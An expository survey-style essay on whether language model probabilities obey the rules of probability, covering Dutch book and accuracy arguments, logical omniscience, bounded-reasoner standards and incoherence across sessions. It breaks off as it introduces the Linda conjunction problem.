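# Probabilistic coherence of language model credences and forecasts

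## Credences, probability rules and ways to get a number from a model

A set of probabilities is probabilistically coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced them all. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, those probabilities are incoherent. At most one party can win, so the two probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. Anyone can see the mistake before the vote, without knowing anything about either party.

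Language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, now produce a great many numbers of this kind. People ask them how likely a natural disaster or an economic outcome is, and Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, suspect that users implicitly trust the answers to come out of one coherent picture of the world. Software acts on the numbers too. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, describe pipelines in which a threshold on the probability of "yes" decides whether a claim gets a flag. In their example, a model asked whether a claim has support answers 0.7, and asked whether the same claim lacks support it answers 0.6, so what the pipeline does depends on which way someone happened to phrase the question. (A bettor can also turn such a pair into a sure loss for the forecaster, the so-called Dutch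 book.)

### The rules

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence and write it as a number from 0 to 1. Probabilism is the norm that credences should obey the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* treats it as a norm of coherence, which concerns how a person's opinions fit together at one time.

The rules themselves are short. Andrei Kolmogorov published them as axioms in 1933. Leaving aside a refinement for infinite lists of events, they come to this, where P(A) is the probability of an event A:

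- P(A) ≥ 0 for every event A (non-negativity).
- P(A) = 1 if A is certain.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B cannot both happen (additivity).

One definition goes with them. The probability of A given B is P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. The rules that researchers test on language models then follow in a line each:

- Complement rule: P(A) + P(not A) = 1, because A and not-A exclude each other and one of the two is certain. The same reasoning makes the probabilities in any partition (a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur) sum to one.
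- Monotonicity: if A guarantees B, then P(A) ≤ P(B), because B consists of A plus the cases of B without A, and those cases cannot have a negative probability.
- Conjunction rule: P(A and B) is at most P(A) and at most P(B), because "A and B" guarantees each of them.
- Lower bound on a conjunction: P(A and B) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1, because P(A) + P(B) counts the overlap twice, so that P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), and P(A or B) cannot exceed 1.
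- Product rule: P(A and B) = P(B) × P(A given B), which is the definition of conditional probability multiplied out.
- Law of total probability: P(X) = the sum of P(z) × P(X given z) over all the outcomes z of a partition, because the events "X and z" exclude each other and together make up X.

Suppose a forecaster gives a party a 0.6 chance of winning and gives high turnout a 0.5 chance. The axioms then allow the chance of both to be anything from 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 to 0.5. If the forecaster also gives the party a 0.8 chance of winning given high turnout, the chance of both must be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the party's chance given low turnout is 0.4, the law of total probability gives it an overall chance of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which matches the direct answer. If the direct answer had been 0.75, the forecaster would be incoherent, giving 0.75 when asked directly and 0.6 when reasoning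 through turnout. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) bases a test on the law of total probability. Instead of high and low turnout, the partition is over something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful or careless, given its track record.

A forecaster can obey one rule of probability and still be incoherent. Suppose exactly one of three parties must win, and a forecaster gives each of them a 0.4 chance of winning and a 0.6 chance of not winning. Each pair satisfies the complement rule, but the three chances of winning sum to 1.2. For this reason, Li and colleagues ask ten questions about each case, using three labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they ask whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also ask which label applies. Once the probabilities of two labels are fixed, all the other answers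 follow. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, distinguishes more generally between checking selected rules and checking whether any single distribution fits all the answers at once. Answers that pass the second check satisfy every rule of probability.

### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

Coherence is the consistency of answers with one another. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the frequencies of true claims at every level. For example, seven in ten of the claims it puts at 0.7 turn out true. Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by stated probability and comparing each bin's average stated probability with its share of right answers. Accuracy is how close each probability comes to the truth, with a true claim counting as 1 and a false claim as 0.

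A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives rain probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.6 for three days and it rains only on the first, the squared gaps are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is about 0.16. Someone who says 0.5 every day gets 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who is certain and wrong every time gets 1. A person whose real credence is q but who states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real credence. Statisticians call scores with this property proper.

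Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) show in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* with the example of a constant guess. If a model gets 60% of its answers right and assigns each one a probability of 0.6, all the answers fall in a single bin, where the average stated probability equals the share of right answers. The calibration error is then zero, even though the stated probabilities don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

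A model that gives every answer the same probability can be perfectly calibrated and still incoherent. Suppose a model answers five questions twice each. It gets two questions right both times, one wrong both times, and the other two right once and wrong once. Six of its ten answers are right, so a constant 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. But where its two answers to a question differ, the model has assigned 0.6 to each of two mutually exclusive answers, and these probabilities sum to 1.2, as in the election forecast. Testing every claim along with its negation would show that the constant 0.6 is miscalibrated, since exactly half of those statements are true. Li and colleagues point out that calibration measured on one form of question does not establish that answers agree across forms.

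Matta and colleagues also object that calibration depends on the set of questions as well as the forecaster. If half the questions are on geography, where a model is right 90% of the time, and half are on chess, where it is right 30% of the time, a model that always reports a credence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated overall, but its credence is 0.3 too low on geography and 0.3 too high on chess.

A dogmatic forecaster, by contrast, can follow every probability rule and still be badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster is certain that the Reds will beat the Blues in an election. They give a Red win a probability of 1, a Blue win 0, and "the Reds win and turnout is high" the same probability as high turnout. These forecasts are coherent, but if the Blues win, both forecasts about the winner get the worst possible Brier score. The axioms don't prevent this because they don't determine which probabilities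 a forecaster should start with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), they fix the values for what is certain and what is impossible, and otherwise only let us derive further probabilities from those already given. Andrews accepts the same limit for language models, since a coherent model's probabilities are well defined but may be terrible.

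Forecasts can be both coherent and calibrated and still be much less accurate than they could be. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives rain 0.3 and no rain 0.7 every day is coherent and calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.21. A better-informed forecaster who gives rain 0.9 before each wet day and 0.1 before each dry day gets a better score, 0.01, despite being slightly miscalibrated, since it always rains after a 0.9.

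### Three kinds of probability from one model

An interviewer mostly has to rely on what a person reports, but a language model's probabilities can be elicited in several ways. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Elicitation, the procedure for obtaining a probability, can therefore use what the model writes, the token probabilities behind the writing, or how the writing varies from run to run. These procedures are not guaranteed to agree, and Li and colleagues even write that a language model "has no single probability for an answer".

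A verbalized probability is a number that the model writes as its answer. The question may ask for the probability of an event, or the model may answer a factual question and then rate its own answer. Matta and colleagues use the second approach. After each answer, they send a follow-up message that asks only for the probability that the guess is correct, and they discard replies that contain no usable number between 0 and 1. Verbalized probabilities can be collected from any model that returns text, including commercial models that reveal nothing else. But the model generates the number token by token, like the rest of its text, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match any quantity inside the model.

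A researcher can also get a token-level probability without having the model write a number. In the most common version, the researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads off the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token. If these are 0.54 and 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens, the result is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, such as capitals or a leading space, since a model may spread its probability over them. The division makes "True" and "False" sum to one within a single question, but the probabilities of a claim and its negation may still not sum to one when the model is asked about them separately, even though the complement rule requires it.

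Other token-level measures use the probability of the answer's own words, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists several. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, its sequence probability is the product of the three, 0.36. Longer answers get lower probabilities just because they have more tokens, so some researchers instead take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is about 0.71 here, as in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025). The geometric mean is a reasonable score for ranking answers, but its values over all possible answers need not sum to one, so it is doubtful whether the probability rules apply to it.

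A sampling frequency is the share of repeated runs in which the model gives a certain answer. If 12 of 16 runs name Canberra as the capital of Australia, the frequency is 0.75. Someone, often a second model, has to decide which differently worded replies count as the same answer. Once the replies are grouped, the shares automatically sum to one, so we would learn nothing about the model by testing that particular rule on sampling frequencies. The frequencies also depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draws are. Lowering it can push 0.75 towards 1 without changing what the model has learned.

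The larger difficulty is that the frequency of a model's answers is a credence only if the randomness of its output matches its uncertainty about the world. Matta and colleagues call this assumption sampling faithfulness. It can fail, because a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain who must answer yes or no does best to say "yes" every time, which makes the frequency of "yes" 1.

### What a test of coherence examines

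Calibration and the Brier score both require known outcomes. A question about the year 2040 cannot contribute to either until 2040, and calibration needs many such questions before the shares in the bins are informative. Coherence can be assessed from just the answers and the logical relations between the questions. Andrews and Sarkar stress this advantage of their own procedure, which applies equally to events that have not happened yet and events whose outcome nobody will ever observe. A consistency check tests whether answers to logically related questions fit together, without using the true answers.

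The tester still has to get the logical relations between the questions right. The two 60% forecasts at the start are incoherent if "winning" means the same thing in both. If one question is about the most votes and the other about the most seats, both parties can win, and two forecasts of 60% may be sensible. Li and colleagues guard against this by repeating in every question the definitions of the labels and the statement that exactly one applies. Andrews suggests keeping the model's role (a weather forecaster, say) the same within each batch, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should cohere.

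Some of the misfit will also be noise. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.62 on one occasion and 0.58 on the next, its probabilities for the claim and its negation will rarely sum to exactly one. Potash therefore asks a subset of the questions in three wordings and separates random variation from incoherence that persists across all three.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, treat credences as mental states and find it plausible, though unproven, that language models have them. They add that even if models do, the numbers researchers report may be generally false, because the techniques for measuring credences may not track them. If a model's answers break a probability rule, its beliefs may be incoherent, the elicitation may have distorted them, or both, and a tester can't tell which from the violation alone.

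Matta and colleagues think we can partly distinguish incoherent beliefs from a faulty procedure for measuring them. If a procedure gives the same number however the question is worded, and the numbers still break the probability rules, they attribute the violation to the beliefs. This seems too quick. A procedure that added 0.1 to every credence would be stable under rewording, but it would make a coherent believer's answers to a claim and its negation sum to 1.2. Passing a test is also ambiguous, since a model that answered 1 to everything would satisfy monotonicity and the product rule without having sensible beliefs.

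The ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants to use the numbers. The pipeline that flags claims uses the model's answers, and if those are inconsistent, it will treat the same case differently under different phrasings, whatever the model believes, if anything.

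## Why incoherence is a fault, and how much a limited reasoner can avoid

### Sure losses

Suppose that either the Reds or the Blues must win an election, and a forecaster gives each of them a 0.6 chance. A ticket that pays $1 if the Reds win is worth $0.60 to the forecaster, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if the Blues win. A bettor who sells the forecaster both tickets collects $1.20 and pays back $1 whoever wins, so the forecaster is sure to lose $0.20 at prices the forecaster thought fair. If the forecaster had given each party a 0.4 chance, the bettor would have bought both tickets for $0.80 and collected $1.

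Breaking the other rules also exposes a forecaster to a guaranteed loss. If a forecaster gives "the Reds win" 0.3 and "the Reds win and turnout is high" 0.5, a bettor can sell the forecaster a ticket on the conjunction for $0.50 and buy a ticket on a Red win for $0.30. Whenever the conjunction ticket pays out, the ticket on a Red win does too, so the bettor keeps at least $0.20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar set of bets for each axiom.

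The Dutch book argument for probabilism starts by linking a person's credence to the price at which they would take either side of a bet. Given that link, incoherent credences make a person willing to accept bets that together lose money in every possible case. That is a defect, so credences ought to be coherent. Frank Ramsey mentioned this vulnerability only in passing, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". Bruno de Finetti made much more of it in 1937, when he identified credences with these betting prices.

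This would be a poor argument if coherent people faced the same danger, but R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny each proved in 1955 that they don't. If all of someone's prices come from one probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an average payoff of zero under that distribution, and so does any finite collection of them. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative average. (The proof needs some care about what counts as a sure loss. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who gives less than 1 to a claim that is already known to be true can lose for certain without breaking any axiom.)

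An incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet, and one who bets might even profit. The forecaster in the example could sell both tickets for a total of $1.20 and pay out $1. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls a set of bets that guarantees a gain a Czech book. Such bets seem to undermine the argument from sure losses, because incoherence allows sure gains too. Hájek answers by letting people accept bets they consider favourable as well as bets they consider exactly fair. Only incoherent forecasters then accept sure losses, but coherent ones can also make sure gains. For example, a coherent forecaster with credences of 0.5 in Red and 0.5 in Blue would buy a Red ticket at $0.40 and a Blue ticket at $0.50, and make $0.10 for certain.

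Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1976) dealt with refusal to bet by considering someone who must post odds and let an opponent choose the bets. Software that acts automatically on a language model's probabilities is in a fairly similar position, because the model has no chance to decline, but there is usually no opponent. The model's incoherence leads to losses when a person looks for a way to exploit it or when two decisions happen to conflict, but may otherwise do no harm.

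A deeper worry is that losing money isn't the same as reasoning badly. If someone offered a prize for being certain that Red will win, being certain would make money but still be unreasonable. Defenders of the argument reply that the sure loss matters only because it comes from valuing the same tickets inconsistently. The two tickets together are worth exactly $1, but the forecaster pays $1.20 for them when buying them one at a time. Ramsey himself objected that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were offered.

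The forecaster can resist this reply too by denying that the value of two bets must equal the sum of their separate values. They could say that either ticket is worth $0.60 alone but only $0.40 to someone who already holds the other. This defense requires seeing both tickets, so it is not available to a language model that prices each one in a separate session.

### Accuracy without money

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), James Joyce tried to remove money from the argument by comparing credences by their distance from the truth. With squared error as the measure (summed here, though the Brier score takes the mean), forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 score (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 if the Reds win, and the same if the Blues win. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The forecaster could have worked this out before the vote, knowing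 nothing about either party. Philosophers say that the second pair accuracy-dominates the first, because its error is lower whichever party wins.

A graph with the Reds' chance on one axis and the Blues' on the other helps explain this result. The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent forecasts form the straight line between them. The forecast (0.6, 0.6) lies off that line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance from (0.5, 0.5) to either outcome is 0.50, and the squared distance between the two forecasts is 0.02. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either outcome is the sum of these, 0.52, so the coherent forecast is closer to both outcomes. With more propositions, the line becomes a solid with the possible outcomes at its corners, and moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point of the solid still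 brings it closer to every corner.

Joel Predd and colleagues (2009) extended this result from squared error to any continuous scoring rule that, like the Brier score, is strictly proper. Under such a rule, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, but there is no such alternative to a coherent set.

The restriction to proper scores matters because under some other scores an incoherent forecaster always does better. Suppose that exactly one of three parties must win and that we measure inaccuracy by the gap between each credence and the truth (1 or 0), without squaring it. A forecaster who gives all three parties 0 is off by 1 in total, while one who gives each party 1/3 is off by 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever party wins. But this measure also rewards exaggeration, since someone who is 60% confident expects the best score from stating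 100%. A sceptic can object that insisting on proper scores favours coherence from the start, because these are the scores by which every coherent forecaster expects their own credences to do best. That objection has some force, although it's hard to see the use of a measure of accuracy that rewards people for overstating their confidence.

Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew (2010) also started from squared error but reached the same conclusion by a different argument. They asked which credences a person could hold while expecting, judged by those same credences, to be as accurate as possible. Someone with credence 0.6 in a Red win and 0.6 in a Blue win weights the two outcomes equally, so they expect a stated chance x for the Reds to have a squared error of 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.6x². This is smallest at x = 0.5, so judged by their own credences, the person should state 0.5 instead of 0.6. In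 general, for credences r in a Red win and b in a Blue win, the expected error is smallest at x = r/(r + b), which equals r only if r and b sum to one (or r is zero).

A coherent forecast can still score worse than an incoherent one. The coherent forecasts 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.02 if the Reds win but 1.62 if the Blues win, which is far worse than the 0.52 that 0.6 and 0.6 score in either case. A coherent forecast beats 0.6 and 0.6 whichever team wins only if it puts the Reds' chance between about 0.49 and 0.51.

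The theorem also doesn't show which forecast was mistaken. If the forecaster had good evidence for 0.6 on the Reds and got only the Blues wrong, the sensible repair is 0.6 and 0.4. That pair scores 0.32 if the Reds win but 0.72 if the Blues do, so it does not dominate the original forecasts. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) turned this into an objection. If the evidence requires 0.6 for the Reds, it rules out all the forecasts that dominate 0.6 and 0.6, so it is unclear why their existence should count against the forecaster. One answer is that being dominated is a reason to abandon the pair, but not to adopt any particular replacement. The forecaster then has to use the evidence to choose among the coherent forecasts.

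### Logical omniscience

Both arguments lead to too strict a standard if we apply them to all of logic and mathematics. For example, nobody knows whether the googolth (10^100th) decimal digit of pi is a 7, and 0.1 seems a sensible credence. But the axioms of arithmetic either prove or refute that the digit is a 7, so a fully coherent reasoner must give the claim a credence of 1 or 0. Philosophers call this requirement to be certain of every logical truth "logical omniscience."

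A credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 also leads to a sure loss if the digit is in fact a 7. Someone who sells a ticket paying $1 for $0.10 loses $0.90, and the claim could not have been false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consequence of this from Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara (1979). Someone forced to post odds on a claim that must be either a logical truth or a logical falsehood is certain to lose at any intermediate value, but might avoid a loss by guessing 0 or 1. It may therefore be wise to post 0 or 1 while keeping a moderate credence, which breaks the link between credences and betting prices that the argument depends on.

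No reasoner can become logically omniscient through effort, because no mechanical procedure can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a logical truth. Such procedures do exist for simple yes-or-no propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not", but they can take too long. One can test a set of probabilities for coherence directly by listing every possible combination of truth values and looking for weights on the combinations that reproduce all the stated probabilities. Twenty independent propositions give about a million combinations, and a hundred give about 10³⁰.

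Better methods exist, but probably none is fast in every case. Suppose someone gives probability 1 to each formula on a list. These probabilities are coherent exactly when some combination of truth values makes all the formulas true, so a fast test of coherence would also solve the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem. No known method solves such problems in time that stays within a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. George Georgakopoulos and colleagues proved in 1988 that testing probabilities for coherence is itself NP-complete.

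Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, studied a version closer to machine learning, in which a model states conditional probabilities in both directions. Suppose the model gives the Reds a 0.8 chance of winning if turnout is high and 0.4 if it is low. The odds on a Red win are then 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, so they are 6 times higher with high turnout. In any joint distribution, the odds on high turnout must also be 6 times higher given a Red win than given a Red loss. For example, high turnout could have a probability of 2/3 given a win and 1/4 given a loss, which are odds of 2 to 1 and 1 to 3. If the model gives high turnout 0.5 in both cases, no joint distribution fits, because turnout would affect the result but the result would provide no evidence about turnout.

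With two outcomes on each side, there is only one such comparison to make. If each side is a string of a hundred yes-or-no variables, the number of comparisons is astronomical, and a single failure makes the answers incoherent. Emerson proves that for probabilities computed by compact circuits, which can imitate neural networks, deciding whether the answers are coherent is co-NP-complete when all probabilities are above zero. A failure is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but there is probably no fast way to establish that none exists. If zeros are allowed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. These results concern the worst case, so they don't rule out checking a small set of probabilities, such as twenty election forecasts.

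Being coherent can also be much easier than checking coherence. A forecaster could write down 1,000 imagined elections, each specifying every fact that questions might concern, and answer each question with the share of elections in which the claim is true. For yes-or-no propositions and their combinations, these answers automatically obey every probability rule and take little time to compute. It is hard, though, to find 1,000 elections that fit the evidence and represent what might really happen. Mathematical claims would also still be difficult, since the forecaster would have to know, for example, which digit of pi to write down.

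A limited reasoner can be perfectly coherent over simple propositions, as is the dogmatist who imagines only one way the election could go. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) infers from the difficulty of checking coherence that any limited reasoner, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. That goes too far if it is meant to cover simple propositions. The difficulty for a limited reasoner is combining coherence with good use of evidence.

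### Standards for limited reasoners

Ian Hacking, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), proposed judging people by the possibilities they recognise. If nobody has shown a person that a claim is contradictory, it remains possible for them, and they may give it a positive credence. The rules of probability apply only to the connections the person knows about. Someone may therefore give 0.1 to each possible value of a distant digit of pi. Giving 0.1 to nine of the values and 0.3 to the tenth would be a fault, because the person knows that the digit has exactly one value and these credences add up to 1.2.

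Daniel Garber (1983) kept more of the standard theory. He let a person have credences about logical connections by treating "this theory implies that observation" as a further claim with its own probability. He wanted to explain how an old observation can support a new theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain, and in 1915 Einstein's theory gained support when he found that general relativity accounts for the drift. On Garber's account, Einstein learned that his theory implied the drift. Garber still requires certainty in every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone, and even these can be too hard to recognise when the formulas are long enough.

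In papers from 2017 and 2018, Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel took a complementary approach, measuring degrees of incoherence and what people gain by reducing it. They argued that reasoners who cannot become fully coherent still have reason to become less incoherent, because moving part of the way towards the right coherent credences brings part of the benefit. In the election example, lowering both credences from 0.6 to 0.55 cuts the sure loss on the two tickets from $0.20 to $0.10 and the squared error from 0.52 to 0.505, whoever wins.

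Reducing measured incoherence doesn't guarantee better forecasts, because the direction of the change matters as well as its size. Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.05 sum to 0.95, only 0.05 short of one, so by that measure they are less incoherent than 0.6 and 0.6. But if the Blues win after being given the 0.05, the squared error is 0.81 + 0.9025, or about 1.71, compared with 0.52 for the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6. Moving straight towards a dominating forecast does guarantee an improvement, but a reasoner can reduce incoherence in many other ways.

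Small violations may also be worth tolerating because stated probabilities can be noisy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), which introduces a set of consistency tests, treats rejecting a forecaster over any deviation as too strict. It models each stated probability as a true value plus random error, and counts a violation only when it exceeds a threshold based on that error. This allowance is separate from Hacking's, which is for ignorance of logic, and a forecaster could need either one without the other.

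Errors that seem harmless for a pair of questions can add up when someone builds a long argument out of the answers. Dragonevskiy extends a theorem of the logician Ernest Adams to calculate how fast. Suppose an argument starts from a claim with probability 0.99 and takes ten steps, each using one further premise with probability 0.99. A coherent reasoner's credence in the conclusion must be at least 1 − 0.01 − 10 × 0.01 = 0.89. If the reasoner may also fall short by 0.01 at each step, the minimum drops to 0.79.

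### Logical induction and limited bettors

Another approach limits the bettor's abilities. If even a sensible reasoner can lose money to someone who knows all of mathematics, perhaps we should worry only about losses to more realistic bettors.

Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed this idea in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets a price between 0 and 1 each day for every mathematical sentence, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell, and its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of days. At any moment, the trader's holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values that the published theorems do not yet rule out.

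A trader exploits the market if these values grow without bound but never fall below some fixed limit, so the trader risks a limited sum for unlimited gains. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. For example, suppose a trader buys a share in a claim and a share in its negation whenever the two prices sum to less than 0.9. It makes at least $0.10 each time, so in a market that satisfies the criterion, this opportunity must eventually stop arising.

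Garrabrant and colleagues derive from this one requirement many of the properties one would want in a reasoner with limited logical knowledge. The price of each sentence converges, and the limiting prices form a coherent probability distribution. Prices can also reflect patterns long before proofs are found. For example, if no efficient method can distinguish the digits of pi at a sequence of distant positions from random digits, the prices of "this digit is a 7" approach 0.1. The researchers also give an algorithm that meets the requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use.

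The criterion is less useful as a test for a language model. It permits incoherence on any particular day, constrains only what happens over an unlimited number of days, and gives no useful bound on how long improvement takes. A bettor who makes $0.20 once from the two 0.6 forecasts has not exploited the forecaster in this sense. A model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can break every probability rule on a finite list of questions without violating the criterion. It is probably the best available account of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, but a tester needs a standard that applies to the answers a model has already given.

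Dragonevskiy supplies a definition for that purpose, by limiting how many claims a bettor can combine. Fix a set of inference rules, such as those for negation and conjunction, and a number k. The bettor may use only portfolios of at most k logically related claims, with a total stake of at most 1. A model meets the standard for k and a tolerance ε if no such bettor can guarantee a profit above ε. (The paper calls this a degree of "understanding", which is a further and more disputable claim.)

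Suppose at most one of three runners can win a race and a forecaster gives each of them 0.5. A bettor can then sell the forecaster tickets at $0.50 each that pay $1 if the named runner wins. A bettor limited to two runners collects $1 but pays back $1 if either wins, so no profit is certain. With all three runners, the bettor collects $1.50 and pays back at most $1, which guarantees a profit of $0.50. The total stake rule reduces each ticket to a third of its size, so the guaranteed profit falls to about $0.17. The forecasts therefore pass every test with k = 2 and fail with k = 3. Raising k can only reveal more incoherence, and for any fixed k the check takes polynomial time. Without a limit on k, the check is the NP-complete problem again.

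A weakness of this definition is that the number of claims in a portfolio is a poor guide to how hard it is to see their connection. "This thousand-digit number is prime" and "this thousand-digit number has a factor other than itself and 1" make a portfolio of two, and their relation is obvious. If the second claim instead names an actual factor, the portfolio is still small, but finding that factor may be beyond any existing computer. So k alone doesn't separate careless reasoners from limited ones, and much depends on which inference rules the tester includes.

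A checker with little computing power might also get help from someone with more. *How to Verify Consistency of Probabilistic Claims* (2026), listed by the aggregator Situational Intelligence, asks whether anyone can verify in polynomial time that a predictor's many conditional probabilities are consistent. The motivation is AI safety, where some researchers want to rely on honest predictions of unwanted events.

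The help could take the form of an interactive proof, an exchange between a verifier with little computing power and a more powerful prover whom the verifier doesn't trust. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) gives protocols of this kind for a different task, checking a claim about how often a model passes a test. Suppose a developer claims that a model passes 90% of a large collection of test cases, and the verifier wants to detect an error of about one percentage point. The verifier draws a random sample on the order of 10,000 cases, asks the developer for the results, and checks that the reported share is near 90%. The verifier then reruns on the order of 100 of those cases, which would probably catch a developer who had falsified enough results to matter. A pass rate is much simpler to check than coherence because it is an average over separate cases. If a similar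 exchange could work for coherence, the hardness of checking a model from scratch would matter less.

### One model, many sessions

Most of these norms assume that we know whose credences we are judging, which is less clear with language models than with people. Testers usually ask each question in a separate session, which uses the same weights but does not include the model's earlier answers. If the model gives a Red win a probability of 0.6 in one session and a Blue win 0.6 in another, it is unclear whether one reasoner has contradicted itself.

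There is a reasonable case that a model is not irrational when its probabilities conflict across sessions. If two people disagree about an election, a bettor can make a guaranteed profit by buying a bet from one and selling it to the other, but that doesn't make either of them irrational. Sessions are like separate people in that none has access to the others, so none can notice the conflict. The sessions may also have different evidence, because anything in the text of a question can affect the model's answer.

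Dragonevskiy makes this last point precise with an example of a training corpus by two authors who write equally often. One always asserts a claim and the other always denies it. The first writes 70% of the time in a formal style and 30% in an informal one, and the second does the reverse. A model that has learned to predict this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor who sells the model a ticket paying $1 if the claim is true for $0.70, and buys the same ticket from it for $0.30, is certain to make $0.40. More data would not remove the difference, because both answers are already exactly right as predictions of the text.

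To the objection that conditioning on style is rational, Dragonevskiy replies that a user who asks formally isn't telling the model anything about whether the claim is true. Style is evidence about the author in the corpus, but a person asking a question chooses it freely, and two phrasings that the deployer regards as equivalent should get the same number. Dragonevskiy measured the problem in four small models by asking the same questions as Russian yes-or-no and English true-or-false items. Bets across the two formats had an average guaranteed profit of between 0.02 and 0.15 per unit staked, depending on the model. This comparison was not the study's planned main test, which found very little incoherence within single formats, but disagreement between formats is the sort that would bother a user.

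Lack of memory is also a weaker excuse for incoherence than it seems. A printed tide table is consistent from page to page because all its numbers came from one calculation. The forecaster with 1,000 imagined elections could likewise answer every question in isolation and stay coherent. Two people may reasonably disagree because they have had different experiences, but two sessions of one model share all their training and may differ by only a word in the question. The model also learns nothing between sessions that could justify a different answer.

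Some proposals for AI safety go further and build the single-reasoner standard into their designs. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines honesty as approximating one Bayesian posterior as closely as the available computing power allows. This posterior is the set of probabilities that results from updating on all the available data. The system can answer directly, or it can generate possible explanations and average its answers over them. Potash explains that a well-trained predictor of this type would give the same answer both ways, and that otherwise its answer would depend on how someone broke down the question. A designer who plans to rely on such a system can hardly excuse a conflict between two of its answers on the grounds that they came from different sessions.

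The single-reasoner standard therefore seems right for anyone who uses a model as one source of probabilities. It gives weaker grounds for calling the model irrational, since that depends on whether the sessions express the opinions of one believer, and the model may not have opinions at all. Similarly, a newspaper's columnists may disagree without any of them being irrational, but a reader who takes every column as the paper's single forecast will still end up with inconsistent beliefs.

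How much blame an inconsistency deserves also depends on how hard it was to see the link between the questions, and asking them in separate sessions can make it harder. "Will the Reds fail to win?" contains everything needed to recognise the negation, so the model could estimate the chance of a Red win and subtract it from one. "Will the Reds win with high turnout?" likewise mentions both parts of the conjunction. Violations here are hard to excuse by lack of computing power. But a model asked only "Will the Greens win?" in a ten-party race has to take the other nine parties into account without being shown them. The rule that the ten chances sum to one is obvious when the ten questions appear together, but takes work to respect when answering only one of them. With an unproved theorem or an unknown factor of a large number, even putting the questions side by side would not help.

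A tester can separate some of these cases by asking the related questions first in separate sessions and then in one. If the answers fit together only in the shared session, the model can apply the link between the questions but doesn't when given one question alone. If the answers conflict even in the shared session, and the link is as simple as negation, limited information doesn't excuse the conflict. The shared session also makes the test easier to pass, because a model that has just written 0.6 for the Reds can get 0.4 for the Blues by subtraction, whether or not 0.6 was a sensible number.

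## Vignette experiments on the conjunction rule and base rates

### The Linda problem

People break the conjunction rule even when both claims are in front of them. Psychologists discovered this with vignettes, short descriptions of a person or situation followed by a question. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known one in 1983. It describes Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. Subjects then chose the more probable of two statements:

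- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

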